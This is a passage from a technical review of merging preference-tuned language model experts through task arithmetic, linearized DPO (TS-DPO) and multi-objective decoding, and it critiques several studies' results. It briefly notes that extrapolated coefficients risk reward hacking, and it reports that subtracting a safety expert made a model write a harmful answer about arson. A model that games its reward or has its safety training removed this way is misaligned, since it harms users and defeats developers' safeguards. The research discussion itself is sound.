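Training the linearized model raised the accuracy of the model with the summed updates by 5.1 points on the small encoder and 3.4 on the large one. In the subtraction test, every method kept about 95% of the starting model's accuracy on ImageNet, a general set of photographs, so the linearized model's greater forgetting was not due to a general loss of accuracy.

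The loss on single tasks was smaller than these gains. Dividing "sum" by "kept" gives a rough estimate of the separate models' accuracy. For the small encoder, this is about 93% with ordinary fine-tuning and 90% with the linearized model. For the large encoder, the gap is about one point. Jin, Hou and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment in *Fine-Tuning Attention Modules Only*, and the same calculation on their figures for the small encoder gives 91% and 89%.

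Linearization can also weaken the separate models so much that their sum becomes less accurate. When Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues started from a classifier trained only on labelled ImageNet photographs, the sum kept a larger share of the separate models' accuracy after linearization (66.1%, up from 52.2%), but its own accuracy fell from 54.9% to 41.8%. A developer should therefore check how well a linearized model learns each objective before counting on a benefit from adding the models.

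Disentanglement seems to come from pre-training. Small encoders with random starting weights reached 48.5% on single tasks after ordinary fine-tuning, but adding their task vectors gave 5.5%, about the same as no training. Linearizing them didn't help (3.8%), which shows that linearization guarantees addition but not disentanglement. Adding $\tau_2$ changes the linearized output on task 1's inputs by exactly $\lambda_2 J(x)\tau_2$, which need not be zero. In pre-trained CLIP this change is often small because the part of the kernel that represents a task is concentrated on that task's images.

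This study provides little evidence from text. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues fine-tuned T5-base, a small language model, to judge the sentiment of film reviews and to answer questions, and found little interference near the starting weights. The inputs differ greatly from one task to another, as they do in the image tasks.

### What adding does to the next token

A language model outputs one score per token, called a logit, and turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum. Let $z_0$ be the starting model's logits at some point in the text and $z_i$ those of linearized expert $i$. Since $J(x)\tau_i = z_i - z_0$, the combined model's logits are

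$$z = z_0 + \sum_i\lambda_i(z_i - z_0) = \Big(1-\sum_i\lambda_i\Big)z_0 + \sum_i\lambda_i z_i.$$

Each logit equals the logarithm of its token's probability plus a constant that is the same for every token, and the final division removes these constants. Exponentiating therefore gives

$$p \;\propto\; p_0^{\,1-\sum_i\lambda_i}\,\prod_i p_i^{\lambda_i},$$

a weighted geometric mixture of the starting model and the experts. For a choice between two tokens, suppose the starting model gives probabilities of (0.5, 0.5), expert 1 gives (0.8, 0.2) and expert 2 gives (0.4, 0.6). With both coefficients at 0.5, the starting model's exponent is zero. The products are $\sqrt{0.8\times0.4} \approx 0.566$ and $\sqrt{0.2\times0.6} \approx 0.346$, and rescaling them to sum to one gives about (0.62, 0.38).

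| Coefficients (λ₁, λ₂) | Exponent of the starting model | Next-token probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0 | (0.80, 0.20) |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | (0.62, 0.38) |
| (1, 1) | −1 | (0.73, 0.27) |
| (1, −1) | 1 | (0.86, 0.14) |

The last two rows are easiest to follow in odds. Expert 1 multiplies the starting model's odds in favour of the first token by 4, and expert 2 divides them by 1.5. Adding both at full strength gives odds of 4/1.5, or about 2.7 to 1, while adding expert 1 and subtracting expert 2 gives 4 × 1.5, or 6 to 1. If both experts triple a rare token's odds, adding them multiplies those odds by nine.

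When the coefficients sum to one, this is the mixture that multi-objective decoding uses to approximate the optimum under a KL penalty. More generally, if each expert were exactly optimal for its own reward and the starting model were the reference model, mixing whole responses would give

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\,1-\sum_i\lambda_i}\prod_i\pi_i^{\lambda_i} \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}\exp\Big(\sum_i\lambda_i r_i/\beta\Big).$$

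With $\lambda = c\mu$, this is the optimum for preference weights $\mu$ under a penalty of $\beta/c$. The ratio of the coefficients sets the balance between the objectives, and their sum sets how far the model may move from the reference. Coefficients of (1, 1) give equal preference weights and half the penalty. In this idealised setting, extrapolation is the same as training with a weaker KL penalty, so extrapolating too far risks the reward hacking that the penalty is meant to prevent.

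Real linearized experts depart from this ideal in two ways. One is that they normalize probabilities at every token, as decoding-time mixing does. Suppose two experts each open a reply with A or B with equal probability. After A, they give the same probabilities for the next and final token. After B, one gives probabilities of (0.9, 0.1) and the other (0.1, 0.9). Mixing token by token with coefficients of 0.5 gives A a probability of 50%. The optimum instead weights each whole response by the geometric mean of the experts' probabilities. These means, taken over the continuations, sum to 1 after A but only to 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6 after B, so the optimum gives A a probability of 1/1.6, or 62.5%. It gives less probability to openings that lead to disagreement, while token-by-token mixing ignores later tokens when it weights the first.

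The other departure is limited capacity. A linearized expert can reach only the logits that a fixed Jacobian allows, and these may be far from the optimum for its reward. In that case the formula for the mixture is still exact, but the experts being mixed are worse. Whether exact addition makes up for this has to be tested for each pair of objectives. TS-DPO tests it by running DPO on a linearized language model.

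### When objectives share the same prompts

Weight disentanglement assumes that each task has its own inputs. A photograph shows a car or a handwritten digit, so adding the car task vector can leave the model's outputs on digits unchanged. But a user wants an answer to be both helpful and brief, so both preference objectives apply to every prompt.

On prompts shared by both tasks, only updates that leave the output unchanged satisfy the definition. If $x$ belongs to both tasks, the combined output must equal $f(x;\theta_0+\lambda_1\tau_1)$ for every $\lambda_2$ and $f(x;\theta_0+\lambda_2\tau_2)$ for every $\lambda_1$. Setting $\lambda_1 = 0$ gives $f(x;\theta_0+\lambda_2\tau_2) = f(x;\theta_0)$, so the second update cannot change the output on $x$, and by symmetry neither can the first.

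Sasaki and Sato (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, answer this by changing what counts as an input. They define a task over triplets $(x, y^+, y^-)$ of a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one, and let the function be the preferred answer's lead in log-probability, multiplied by DPO's constant $\beta$. Its gradient at the starting weights is

$$\Phi = \beta\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_{\theta_0}(y^+\mid x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_{\theta_0}(y^-\mid x)\big).$$

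To first order, adding $\lambda\tau$ changes the lead by $\lambda\,\tau\cdot\Phi$. The helpfulness update therefore has little effect on harmlessness if $\tau_{\text{help}}\cdot\Phi$ is close to zero on harmlessness triplets, even when both objectives use the same prompts. The model's replies can change as long as the other objective's pairs keep their ranking.

Sasaki and Sato argue that the input sets are now disjoint because every triplet belongs to the dataset whose labellers produced it. But this does not resolve the most important conflicts, where the objectives rank the same two answers in opposite orders. Suppose labellers rate answer A as more helpful than B, and B as more harmless than A. The triplets $(x, A, B)$ and $(x, B, A)$ are different inputs, but swapping the answers flips the sign of $\Phi$. If the helpfulness update raises A's lead over B by 2, it therefore lowers B's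 lead over A by 2. No training method can disentangle such a pair, since the two objectives require opposite rankings. Disentanglement over triplets is possible only where different pairs, or different features of the answers, distinguish the objectives.

### Why DPO updates may overlap less

Sasaki and Sato's main result gives a reason to expect DPO to produce small overlaps. With the lead linearized, the DPO loss for pair $i$ becomes $\log(1+\exp(-\Phi_i\cdot\Delta\theta))$, which is ordinary logistic regression on the vectors $\Phi_i$. The gradient of this loss has a factor of $\sigma(-m_i)$, where $m_i = \Phi_i\cdot\Delta\theta$ is how far training has increased the preferred answer's lead. This factor is 0.5 at the start and 0.007 once $m_i$ reaches 5, so pairs that the model has learned soon contribute almost nothing to the gradient.

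If some update can rank every pair correctly, a known theorem about logistic regression implies that the direction of $\Delta\theta$ approaches the one that maximises the smallest lead over all pairs as training continues. This maximum-margin direction depends only on the support pairs, which are the pairs with the smallest lead. For example, let three pairs have $\Phi$ vectors of (3, 0), (0, 1) and (3, 3). The maximum-margin direction is $(1, 3)/\sqrt{10}$, which gives leads of 0.95, 0.95 and 3.8. The third pair is not a support pair, so deleting it would not change the direction.

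Sasaki and Sato use the term dual sparsity for a combination of two kinds of sparsity. One is data-level sparsity, which means that few pairs determine the update. They calculated that for GPT-2 Medium (355 million parameters, 2019), at most 11 of 100 training pairs could be support pairs in the linearized problem. For more recent models, they measured the share of the gradient factor, summed over training, that came from the top tenth of 1,000 pairs. After three epochs (passes through the data), this share was 52% for Llama-3-8B and 44% for Mistral-7B. After one epoch it was 11–12%, barely above the 10% that an even spread would give, so training for a single epoch is likely to produce little of this effect.

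Parameter-level sparsity means that each $\Phi_i$ is close to zero for most weights. Two answers to one prompt often begin with the same words, and the gradients for those shared words cancel. In a representative $\Phi$ vector from each of five models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters, 91–95% of entries were near zero. For supervised fine-tuning, whose gradient comes from the preferred answer alone, the share was 4–20%. The gradients cancel exactly only up to the first word that differs, because the same word has a different gradient in a different context. Sasaki and Sato acknowledge that the sparsity may disappear for answers with nothing in common, and they assume it in their theorem rather than derive it.

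Interference was measured by multiplying the update direction for helpfulness by the average gradient vector of a second task, either harmlessness or the UltraFeedback ratings. It was 11 to 35 times lower with DPO than with supervised fine-tuning, in a test on GPT-2 only, with 100 pairs.

These ratios probably exaggerate the difference. The DPO gradient includes the factor $\beta$ and the supervised one does not, so with $\beta = 0.1$, a common setting, the constant alone would make the DPO figure ten times smaller. The measure also doesn't distinguish benefit from harm. A positive product means that training for helpfulness also raises the preferred answer's lead on the other task. To avoid the problem of scale, Sasaki and Sato also took the 1% of weights with the largest average gradients for each task and calculated what share of the combined set belonged to both. For helpfulness and harmlessness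 on GPT-2 Medium, the share was 11% with DPO and 49% with supervised fine-tuning. This is good evidence that DPO updates overlap less, though not that they overlap 35 times less.

The merging test is more relevant to developers. Sasaki and Sato trained GPT-2 Medium separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, added the two task vectors, and scaled the sum by a coefficient chosen on validation data.

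| Training | Helpfulness: separate → merged | Loss | Harmlessness: separate → merged | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.631 → 0.521 | 0.110 | 0.625 → 0.523 | 0.102 |
| DPO | 0.668 → 0.641 | 0.027 | 0.645 → 0.619 | 0.026 |

Merging lowered DPO's scores about a quarter as much as it lowered those of supervised fine-tuning. The two methods had differed more on the interference measure, by a factor of 17 for the same model and tasks, but Sasaki and Sato note that merged performance depends on more than overlap. They chose the coefficient separately for each target task, so the two scores in a row need not belong to a single merged model. When the second task was UltraFeedback, DPO lost 0.036 on helpfulness and 0.014 on UltraFeedback, again less than supervised fine-tuning did.

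These experiments used ordinary DPO, with linearization only for analysis. The results help explain why adding DPO task vectors works as well as it does without linearized training, and they mean that linearization has less interference to remove. But GPT-2 is very small by 2026 standards, and the interference and merging results still need to be tested on a larger model.

### Cheaper routes to disentanglement

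Linearization permanently slows the model down, so researchers have looked for ways to get its benefits from an ordinary network. Jin and colleagues fine-tuned only the attention modules, the parts of a transformer that let each token use information from the others. They compared each fine-tuned network with its linearized version and found that the two matched more closely when only the attention weights had changed.

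On the small CLIP encoder, adding eight task vectors gave 78.4% with attention-only tuning, 76.3% with linearized training and 70.0% with ordinary fine-tuning. On Flan-T5-base, a language model with 222 million parameters, the averages over seven language tasks were 85.3%, 77.8% and 73.2%, respectively. Attention-only tuning took 10 minutes, compared with 41 for linearized training and 18 for ordinary fine-tuning, and the resulting model runs at normal speed.

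It is less clear that restricting training to attention explains the gain. Jin and colleagues also trained the weights and biases of both the attention modules and the feed-forward layers, which together make up most of a transformer. The model with the summed updates reached 77.8% on the same CLIP encoder, so most of the gain over ordinary fine-tuning remained without the restriction. LoRA adapters are often applied to the same attention matrices, so developers who use them may already get part of the benefit.

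Porrello, Buzzega and colleagues (2026), in *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature*, keep linearized training and add a penalty for disturbing other tasks. In a linearized model, adding $\tau'$ changes the output on an input from task $t$ by $J(x)\tau'$. The average squared change, for a coefficient of 1, is

$$\tau'^\top G_t\,\tau', \qquad G_t = \text{the average of } J(x)^\top J(x) \text{ over task } t\text{'s inputs}.$$

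A team can share $G_t$ while keeping its data private. But the block of $G_t$ for a single 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix has about 280 trillion entries. Porrello and colleagues therefore approximate each block with two much smaller matrices, one describing the layer's typical inputs and the other how sensitive the network's output is to the layer's output. Together these have about 34 million entries for the same layer. Their method, TAK, also merges the matrices of all the other tasks into one pair per layer, so the penalty doesn't need more memory or compute as the number of tasks grows.

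One study compared most of these methods. The table gives the percentage accuracy after adding the task vectors. The T5-base column covers six tasks, mostly about whether one sentence follows from another.

| Method | Small CLIP, coefficient 1 | Small CLIP, best coefficient | T5-base, best coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 32.0 | 73.5 | 75.7 |
| Attention-only | 22.5 | 78.2 | 72.9 |
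| Attention-only with TAK | 60.3 | 83.1 | – |
| Linearized | 76.7 | 78.8 | 76.9 |
| Linearized with TAK | 85.8 | 86.0 | 78.7 |
| Linearized with τJp | 85.0 | 85.6 | 81.3 |
| Separate models, not added | – | 90.9 | 85.9 |

The first column shows how much linearization helps when the coefficients can't be tuned. Adding ordinary task vectors at full strength lowered the model's accuracy below its starting 48.4%, while linearized ones came within about 2 points of their best result. With TAK, tuning made almost no difference. τJp, a 2025 method that penalises the same kind of change using the other tasks' actual data, did better on text but took about three times as long to train.

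Attention-only tuning did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on T5-base, which contradicts Jin and colleagues' result on Flan-T5-base. The two studies used different tasks and starting models, and Flan-T5 had already learned to follow instructions on many tasks. The method may depend on a starting model that needs little change. Instruction-tuned chatbots would meet that condition, but neither study tested preference alignment.

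TAK's penalty would also suppress what the helpfulness expert is supposed to learn if helpfulness and brevity use the same prompts, because it penalises every change in output on brevity's prompts. A version for preferences could replace $J$ with $\Phi$ and penalise only changes in the other objective's DPO lead. This would protect the brevity ranking while letting replies change in other ways, but it would still restrict the helpfulness expert on pairs where the two objectives disagree.

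Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*, propose a penalty that needs no information about other tasks. They start from an ideal case in which each task relies on its own internal features, each corresponding to one column of a weight matrix. The task vector for traffic signs then changes only the traffic-sign columns. The output for a car photograph doesn't depend on those columns, so to first order the two tasks cannot interfere. Liu and colleagues prove that the columns belonging to different tasks would also be orthogonal in this case. Real tasks share features, so their method, OrthoReg, adds a term to the training loss that pushes the columns of each weight update to be orthogonal to one another. They prove that this reduces interference, and report consistent gains when they add it to several task-arithmetic methods.

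They support the ideal case by showing that the angles between columns in a pre-trained CLIP model cluster tightly around 90°. This is weak evidence, because two random columns of 768 numbers, the width of that model, would usually form an angle within about 4° of 90°. Preferences also seem less likely than image classes to rely on separate features, since a helpful answer and a brief one both depend on understanding the same question.

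## Direct preference optimization in the tangent space

Tangent-space direct preference optimization (TS-DPO) trains a linearized language model on preference pairs for one objective at a time, then adds the resulting updates. Erdogan proposed it in a February 2026 preprint and tested it on one small model with two objectives, helpfulness and verbosity. TS-DPO did better than adding ordinary DPO task vectors when the coefficients strongly favored short answers. At other settings, it is unclear which method is better, and some of the published scores contradict each other.

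### How the method works

The starting weights $\theta_0$ never change. TS-DPO learns a separate update for each objective and combines the updates afterwards:

1. For objective $i$, create an update $\Delta\theta_i$ with one entry per weight, starting at zero.
2. For each labelled pair, compute the linearized logits $f(x;\theta_0) + J(x)\,\Delta\theta_i$ and convert them into probabilities for the two answers.
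3. Apply the DPO loss to those probabilities, with the starting model as the reference, and adjust only $\Delta\theta_i$.
4. At inference, choose the coefficients, add up the scaled updates and generate text from the linearized model.

As in any linearized model, the logits add exactly, but the DPO scores add only approximately because converting logits to log-probabilities subtracts a normalising term that depends on every logit. Sasaki and Sato's analysis of support pairs linearizes the preferred answer's whole lead, so it describes TS-DPO only approximately.

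How much TS-DPO differs from ordinary DPO depends on how far ordinary training moves the weights. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) proves that a linear approximation to DPO becomes as accurate as desired when $\beta$ is large enough, because a strong penalty keeps the model close to its starting weights. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses regularisation to make fine-tuning behave like its linearized version. Under those conditions, ordinary DPO task vectors should add almost as well as tangent-space ones, and the combined model would run as fast as an ordinary model. TS-DPO is worth the extra computation only if ordinary training goes beyond the linear range and the linearized model can still learn the preference.

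### The experiment

Erdogan started from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a 1-billion-parameter model from 2024, and used 6,000 preference pairs per objective from HelpSteer and UltraFeedback. Training took about 3.5 hours on a V100 graphics processor, compared with 2.5 hours for ordinary DPO.

The preprint's main claim is that TS-DPO covers more of the Pareto front than scalarized DPO, which trains one model on a fixed mixture of the objectives. This comparison favors TS-DPO because it produces a whole set of points, while each scalarized run produces only one. Task-vector DPO, which trains an ordinary model for each objective and adds the weight differences, is a more informative baseline. The rest of this section refers to task-vector DPO as "DPO".

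The main test used a reward model to score the models' answers to 100 prompts. Wang and colleagues built this reward model for Directional Preference Alignment, and the open-source project RLHFlow hosts it. Scores run from 0 to 100, and lower verbosity counts as better. The reward model was trained on the same two datasets that supplied the training pairs, so its scores are not an independent measure of the answers.

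Erdogan varied the coefficients in three sweeps, where $\lambda_1$ multiplies the helpfulness update and $\lambda_2$ the verbosity update:

- Interpolation: the coefficients sum to one, from (0, 1) to (1, 0).
- Addition: $\lambda_1$ stays at 1 and $\lambda_2$ rises from 0 to 1.
- Extrapolation: $\lambda_1$ stays at 1 and $\lambda_2$ rises from 0 to 5.

No sweep includes the starting model at (0, 0), any negative coefficient, or a helpfulness coefficient above 1. The table reproduces some of the published reward scores.

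| Sweep | (λ₁, λ₂) | DPO: helpfulness / verbosity | TS-DPO: helpfulness / verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpolation | (0, 1) | 51.11 / 49.14 | 56.66 / 59.83 |
| | (0.5, 0.5) | 53.06 / 56.38 | 54.14 / 58.72 |
| | (1, 0) | 31.50 / 23.69 | 51.83 / 55.11 |
| Addition | (1, 0) | 50.54 / 49.56 | 54.50 / 54.03 |
| | (1, 0.5) | 51.72 / 51.31 | 54.50 / 59.21 |
| | (1, 1) | 51.11 / 49.14 | 51.74 / 55.02 |
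| Extrapolation | (1, 0) | 51.30 / 49.54 | 51.83 / 55.11 |
| | (1, 1) | 50.87 / 50.07 | 56.59 / 59.67 |
| | (1, 2) | 39.21 / 24.39 | 55.77 / 51.74 |
| | (1, 3) | 33.32 / 12.00 | 51.66 / 37.12 |
| | (1, 4.5) | 32.89 / 10.01 | 46.56 / 24.28 |
| | (1, 5) | 33.07 / 9.95 | 44.68 / 20.57 |

### Where TS-DPO is ahead

At a verbosity of about 24.3, TS-DPO scores 46.56 for helpfulness and DPO scores 39.21. This 7.35-point gap is the best evidence for the method. For every DPO model in the full results with a verbosity above 20.57, the extrapolation sweep contains a TS-DPO model that is more helpful and less verbose.

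Only DPO gets below that level. Its verbosity falls to about 10, with a helpfulness of 33, so its answers may be too short to be useful. If a user weights helpfulness and brevity linearly, DPO's briefest model beats TS-DPO's only when brevity has more than about 52% of the weight. TS-DPO might become less verbose with larger coefficients, since its verbosity was still falling by about 3 or 4 points per step when the sweep ended.

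The hypervolume result is less clear than the direct comparison because it depends on the reference point. With a reference point of 30 for helpfulness and 60 for verbosity, TS-DPO's extrapolation sweep has a hypervolume of 839, against 545 for DPO. With the worst scores on the scale, 0 and 100, as the reference point, the hypervolumes are 4,306 and 4,098, so TS-DPO's lead falls from 54% to 5%.

TS-DPO's advantage comes entirely from extrapolation. In the addition sweep, every TS-DPO model is more helpful than every DPO model but also more verbose, so neither method dominates. In the interpolation sweep, verbosity ranges from 24 to 57 for DPO and from 55 to 60 for TS-DPO, so TS-DPO offers less choice when two experts are averaged in the ordinary way.

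The two methods were trained at different learning rates, which makes it harder to say why TS-DPO extrapolates better. For helpfulness, Erdogan used $5\times10^{-5}$ with DPO and $10^{-5}$ with TS-DPO. For verbosity, the rates were $10^{-5}$ and $5\times10^{-6}$. Tuning each method separately is reasonable, but a coefficient of 2 then changes each model by a different amount, so only the fronts are comparable, not the individual rows. DPO might also extrapolate better if it had trained at a lower rate and stayed closer to its initial weights. Repeating both methods at several learning rates and comparing the best fronts would separate the effect of linearization from that of the training settings.

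### Scores that contradict each other

The evaluation used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, so the same model should get the same scores on the same prompts. But DPO's helpfulness at (1, 0) is 31.50 in one sweep, 50.54 in another and 51.30 in the third, and TS-DPO's at (1, 1) is 51.74 in one sweep and 56.59 in another.

A separate measure, the share of labelled pairs that the model ranks correctly, agrees to within 0.002 for these repeated settings, so the models are probably the same and the error is probably in the reward scores.

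The most likely explanation is that some columns of reward scores are reversed. DPO scores 51.11 and 49.14 both at (0, 1) in the interpolation sweep and at (1, 1) in the addition sweep, although those are different models. If both columns are reversed, both pairs of scores belong to (1, 0), where they should match. The score of 31.50 would then belong to the verbosity expert, which is much more plausible for a model trained to be brief.

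Reversing TS-DPO's addition column as well would bring its three helpfulness scores at (1, 0) to within 0.1 of each other, but its two scores at (1, 1) would still differ by about 2 points for helpfulness and almost 6 for verbosity. The full results give no error bars, and 100 prompts is a small sample. The 7.35-point gap is larger than these unexplained differences, but not by enough to be conclusive without a second run.

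The comparison of fronts would still hold if the coefficient column were reversed, because a front depends only on the scores a method reached. The claim that TS-DPO gives smooth control over preferences also depends on the coefficients that produced those scores. In TS-DPO's published interpolation sweep, moving all the weight from the helpfulness update to the verbosity update raises helpfulness from 51.83 to 56.66 and verbosity from 55.11 to 59.83. Both scores change fairly smoothly, but in the wrong direction.

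Reversing this column too would correct the direction but break the exact match between its scores at (1, 0) and those in the extrapolation sweep. The sweep has a similar problem, because verbosity rises until $\lambda_2$ reaches 1 and falls below its initial value only at $\lambda_2 = 2$, so a user who asked for slightly shorter answers would get longer ones.

### Ranking the labelled pairs

The accuracies on labelled pairs tell a different story from the reward scores.

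| (λ₁, λ₂) | DPO: helpfulness / verbosity accuracy | TS-DPO: helpfulness / verbosity accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.799 / 0.279 | 0.786 / 0.305 |
| (0, 1) | 0.710 / 0.391 | 0.693 / 0.396 |
| (0.7, 0.3) | 0.786 / 0.294 | 0.775 / 0.322 |
| (1, 0.3) | 0.446 / 0.405 | 0.791 / 0.319 |
| (1, 1) | 0.423 / 0.461 | 0.792 / 0.365 |
| (1, 5) | 0.449 / 0.437 | 0.739 / 0.419 |

Adding the full verbosity update to DPO's helpfulness expert lowers its helpfulness accuracy from 0.80 to 0.42, even though the verbosity expert alone scores 0.71. With TS-DPO, the accuracy stays at 0.79, and adding five times the verbosity update lowers it only to 0.74, as we would hope from a method that removes interactions between updates.

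The fall in DPO's accuracy is oddly abrupt, though. Accuracy is 0.786 at (0.7, 0.3) and falls to 0.446 when only the helpfulness coefficient is raised to 1. The quality of the generated answers barely changes, with helpfulness scores between 50 and 52 throughout the addition sweep.

Strong interactions between the two updates could cause the fall, but so could a coding error. If the code applied the coefficients to the experts' full weights instead of their task vectors, only the combinations whose coefficients sum to one would be correct. The published accuracies fit that pattern, but they are also consistent with real interference.

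All the verbosity accuracies are below chance (0.5). Even the experts trained only on verbosity pairs favour the wrong answer about 60% of the time. Swapped labels wouldn't explain this, because reversing them would give the verbosity experts about 0.6 but the helpfulness experts about 0.7, which would make the helpfulness experts better at judging brevity.

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) offers a partial explanation. DPO rewards a model for improving on the reference, and a model can improve a great deal without changing which answer it considers more probable. Suppose the reference model gives the worse answer a log-probability that is higher by $c$. The trained model ranks the pair correctly only if the DPO score of the better answer leads by more than $\beta c$, which means that the loss on that pair must fall below

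$$\log\big(1 + e^{-\beta c}\big).$$

The DPO loss on each pair starts at 0.69. Suppose the reference model favors the rejected answer by a log-probability gap of $c$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss has to fall to 0.31 before the model ranks the pair correctly if $c = 10$, and to 0.007 if $c = 50$. Gaps of that size are plausible for long answers because log-probabilities add up over tokens. The pairs that a DPO model ranks correctly tend to be those that its reference model already ranked correctly. If Erdogan's accuracies compare the raw probabilities of the two answers, they may mostly reflect which answers already had higher probability under Llama before training. A row for the starting model would have shown whether they do.

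Limited capacity could also contribute. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator* gives an example in which DPO reverses a preference because the model, a simple softmax over linear scores, cannot represent the true reward.

A case with one trainable weight $w$ shows how this can happen. Suppose the model scores answer A at 0, B at $w$ and C at $3w$, and labellers rank C first, A second and B last. If most of the training pairs compare C with A, training makes $w$ positive, and the model then scores B above A. A linearized language model has far more weights, but its fixed Jacobian restricts it in the same way. This restriction can't be the whole explanation, since ordinary DPO did about as badly on verbosity.

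### What the geometry can show

Erdogan also found that the helpfulness and verbosity updates were nearly orthogonal, and takes this as a sign that the method separates the two preferences. The feed-forward layers changed more than the attention modules. TS-DPO's updates were larger overall than DPO's and more concentrated in the deeper layers, while DPO's were spread more evenly.

Near-orthogonal updates are weak evidence that the objectives are separate, because even two random updates to a billion weights typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.00003. *OrthAlign* (2026) deliberately assigns the objectives to orthogonal subspaces during training.

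Orthogonal updates can still interfere, because their effect on the output also depends on the Jacobian. For a model with two weights and Jacobian $J = (1, 1)$, the updates (1, 0) and (0, 1) are orthogonal, but each raises the same output by 1. Whether an update for one objective disturbs another depends on how it changes the other objective's outputs.

The second analysis comes closer to this by comparing activations, the numbers a network computes from its input. For each prompt, Erdogan recorded how much each update changed the hidden state at the last token. Erdogan then used canonical correlation analysis to find the combination of helpfulness changes and the combination of verbosity changes that are most strongly correlated across prompts. Repeating this for combinations uncorrelated with the earlier ones gives a list of correlations from strongest to weakest. The correlations decrease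 faster down the list for TS-DPO than for DPO, so the two objectives share fewer strongly related directions.

The fast fall-off in the correlations is compatible with better separation, but the measure ignores the sign and size of the changes. If the verbosity update reversed every change that the helpfulness update made, all the correlations would be 1, just as if the two updates made identical changes. A fast fall-off could also mean that linearized training changes the hidden states in fewer ways overall. Erdogan computed TS-DPO's changes with the first-order formula and DPO's from the fine-tuned network, so part of the difference between their results may come from the approximation.

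### Running cost and missing comparisons

According to the preprint, the implementation lacks key–value caching, the standard technique of storing intermediate results for earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. To write 500 tokens without a cache, a model processes about 125,000 token positions instead of 500, not counting the prompt. The method allows caching, but a cache for a linearized model would have to store each earlier token's keys and values together with their rates of change, which takes twice the memory of an ordinary cache.

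Erdogan also warns that greedy decoding may favour short answers, which matters when brevity is one of the two objectives. Greedy decoding also hides small changes in the probabilities. If an update reduces the odds between the top two tokens from 3:1 to 1.1:1, the text stays the same, whereas ordinary sampling would pick the second token almost twice as often.

The experiment covers one model size and two objectives, and Erdogan says that establishing a consistent improvement over task-vector DPO would take more experiments.

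Erdogan left out the closest competitor, Directional Preference Alignment, because its full training code is not public. This matches RLHFlow's *Directional Preference Alignment* page, which links to code for training the reward model and to the finished language model.

A limited comparison was still possible, because RLHFlow provides a 7-billion-parameter model that takes the weights on helpfulness and verbosity in its prompt. Running it on the same 100 prompts would have shown what front a prompt-conditioned model reaches on the same scale. It would have had the advantages of being larger and of having been trained on data selected with the same reward model used for scoring.

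No replication of TS-DPO appears to have been published by October 2026, and the most closely related later work uses linearization for other purposes. *From Task Affinities to Optimal Allocations* (2026) uses linearized task vectors to measure how similar fine-tuning tasks are.

*Distilling Linearized Behavior into Non-Linear Fine-Tuning for Effective Task Arithmetic* (2026) aims to transfer the benefits of a linearized model to an ordinary network. Applying this approach to preference pairs could remove the Jacobian–vector product from inference, which is the main practical objection to TS-DPO. The objectives could still interfere, because even linearized task vectors can change each other's outputs.

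## Interference between merged models and training that reduces it

Linearized training removes the interactions between updates but makes the resulting model permanently slower. The alternative is to keep the ordinary network and train the experts to merge well.

When a merge fails, the merged model may do worse than a model trained directly on the user's mixture of rewards, behave mostly like one expert, or produce nonsense. To find the cause, a developer can combine the same experts during decoding instead of averaging their weights. If that works, the problem is the averaging rather than the experts.

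Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024) introduced multi-objective decoding (MOD) in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* and compared it with merging model parameters. They trained three experts from LLaMA-2-7B with PPO, for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. With equal weights on the three objectives, MOD's overall reward was 12.8% higher than the merged model's. The difference was much larger with negative coefficients. With coefficients of 5 for a helpfulness expert and −4 for a safety expert, MOD wrote a fluent, harmful answer to a question about arson, while the merged model repeated the word "Start".

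### What averaging can miss

Shi and colleagues also proved that averaging can fail even when every expert is perfect. Their theorem concerns a version of Rame and colleagues' second hypothesis, that for any preference weights $\mu$, the best model is some average of the experts.

"Best" takes into account the penalty for moving away from the reference model. The KL divergence belongs to a family of penalties called f-divergences, which have the form $\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}[f(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})]$ for a convex function $f$ with $f(1)=0$, and $f(x) = x\log x$ gives KL. The theorem states that for KL and almost every other f-divergence, there is at least one network, set of rewards and choice of $\mu$ for which no average of the experts is the best model.

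Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization*, restate the theorem in nearly identical words, so the result is Shi and colleagues' and dates from 2024. They give this counterexample for the KL penalty:

1. A model chooses among three answers. Objective 1 gives a reward of 1 to answer 1 and 0 to the others, and objectives 2 and 3 do the same for answers 2 and 3. The reference model gives all three answers equal probability, and $\beta = 1$. The best model for $\mu$ then has logits equal to $\mu$, up to a constant added to all three.
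2. The network has a constant input of 1, three hidden units and three outputs. In expert $i$, one weight of 1 connects the input to hidden unit $i$, another weight of 1 connects that unit to answer $i$, and every other weight is zero. Answer $i$ therefore gets a logit of 1, which is optimal for objective $i$.
3. Averaging the experts shrinks both weights on path $i$ to $\lambda_i$. The logit of answer $i$ is their product, $\lambda_i^2$.
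4. A user with $\mu = (0, 1/3, 2/3)$ needs $\lambda_1^2 = t$, $\lambda_2^2 = t + 1/3$ and $\lambda_3^2 = t + 2/3$ for some constant $t$, which cannot be negative because $\lambda_1^2$ cannot be.
5. The coefficients then add up to at least $0 + 0.58 + 0.82 = 1.39$. In an average they must add up to 1, so no average gives this user the best model.

The failure occurs because two weights multiply each other, like the interaction that linearization removes. It does modest harm in this example. The last column below shows how much of the possible improvement over the reference model each model achieves for this user, counting the KL penalty.

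| Model | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0% |
| Average with λ = μ | 27.2% | 30.4% | 42.4% | 87% |
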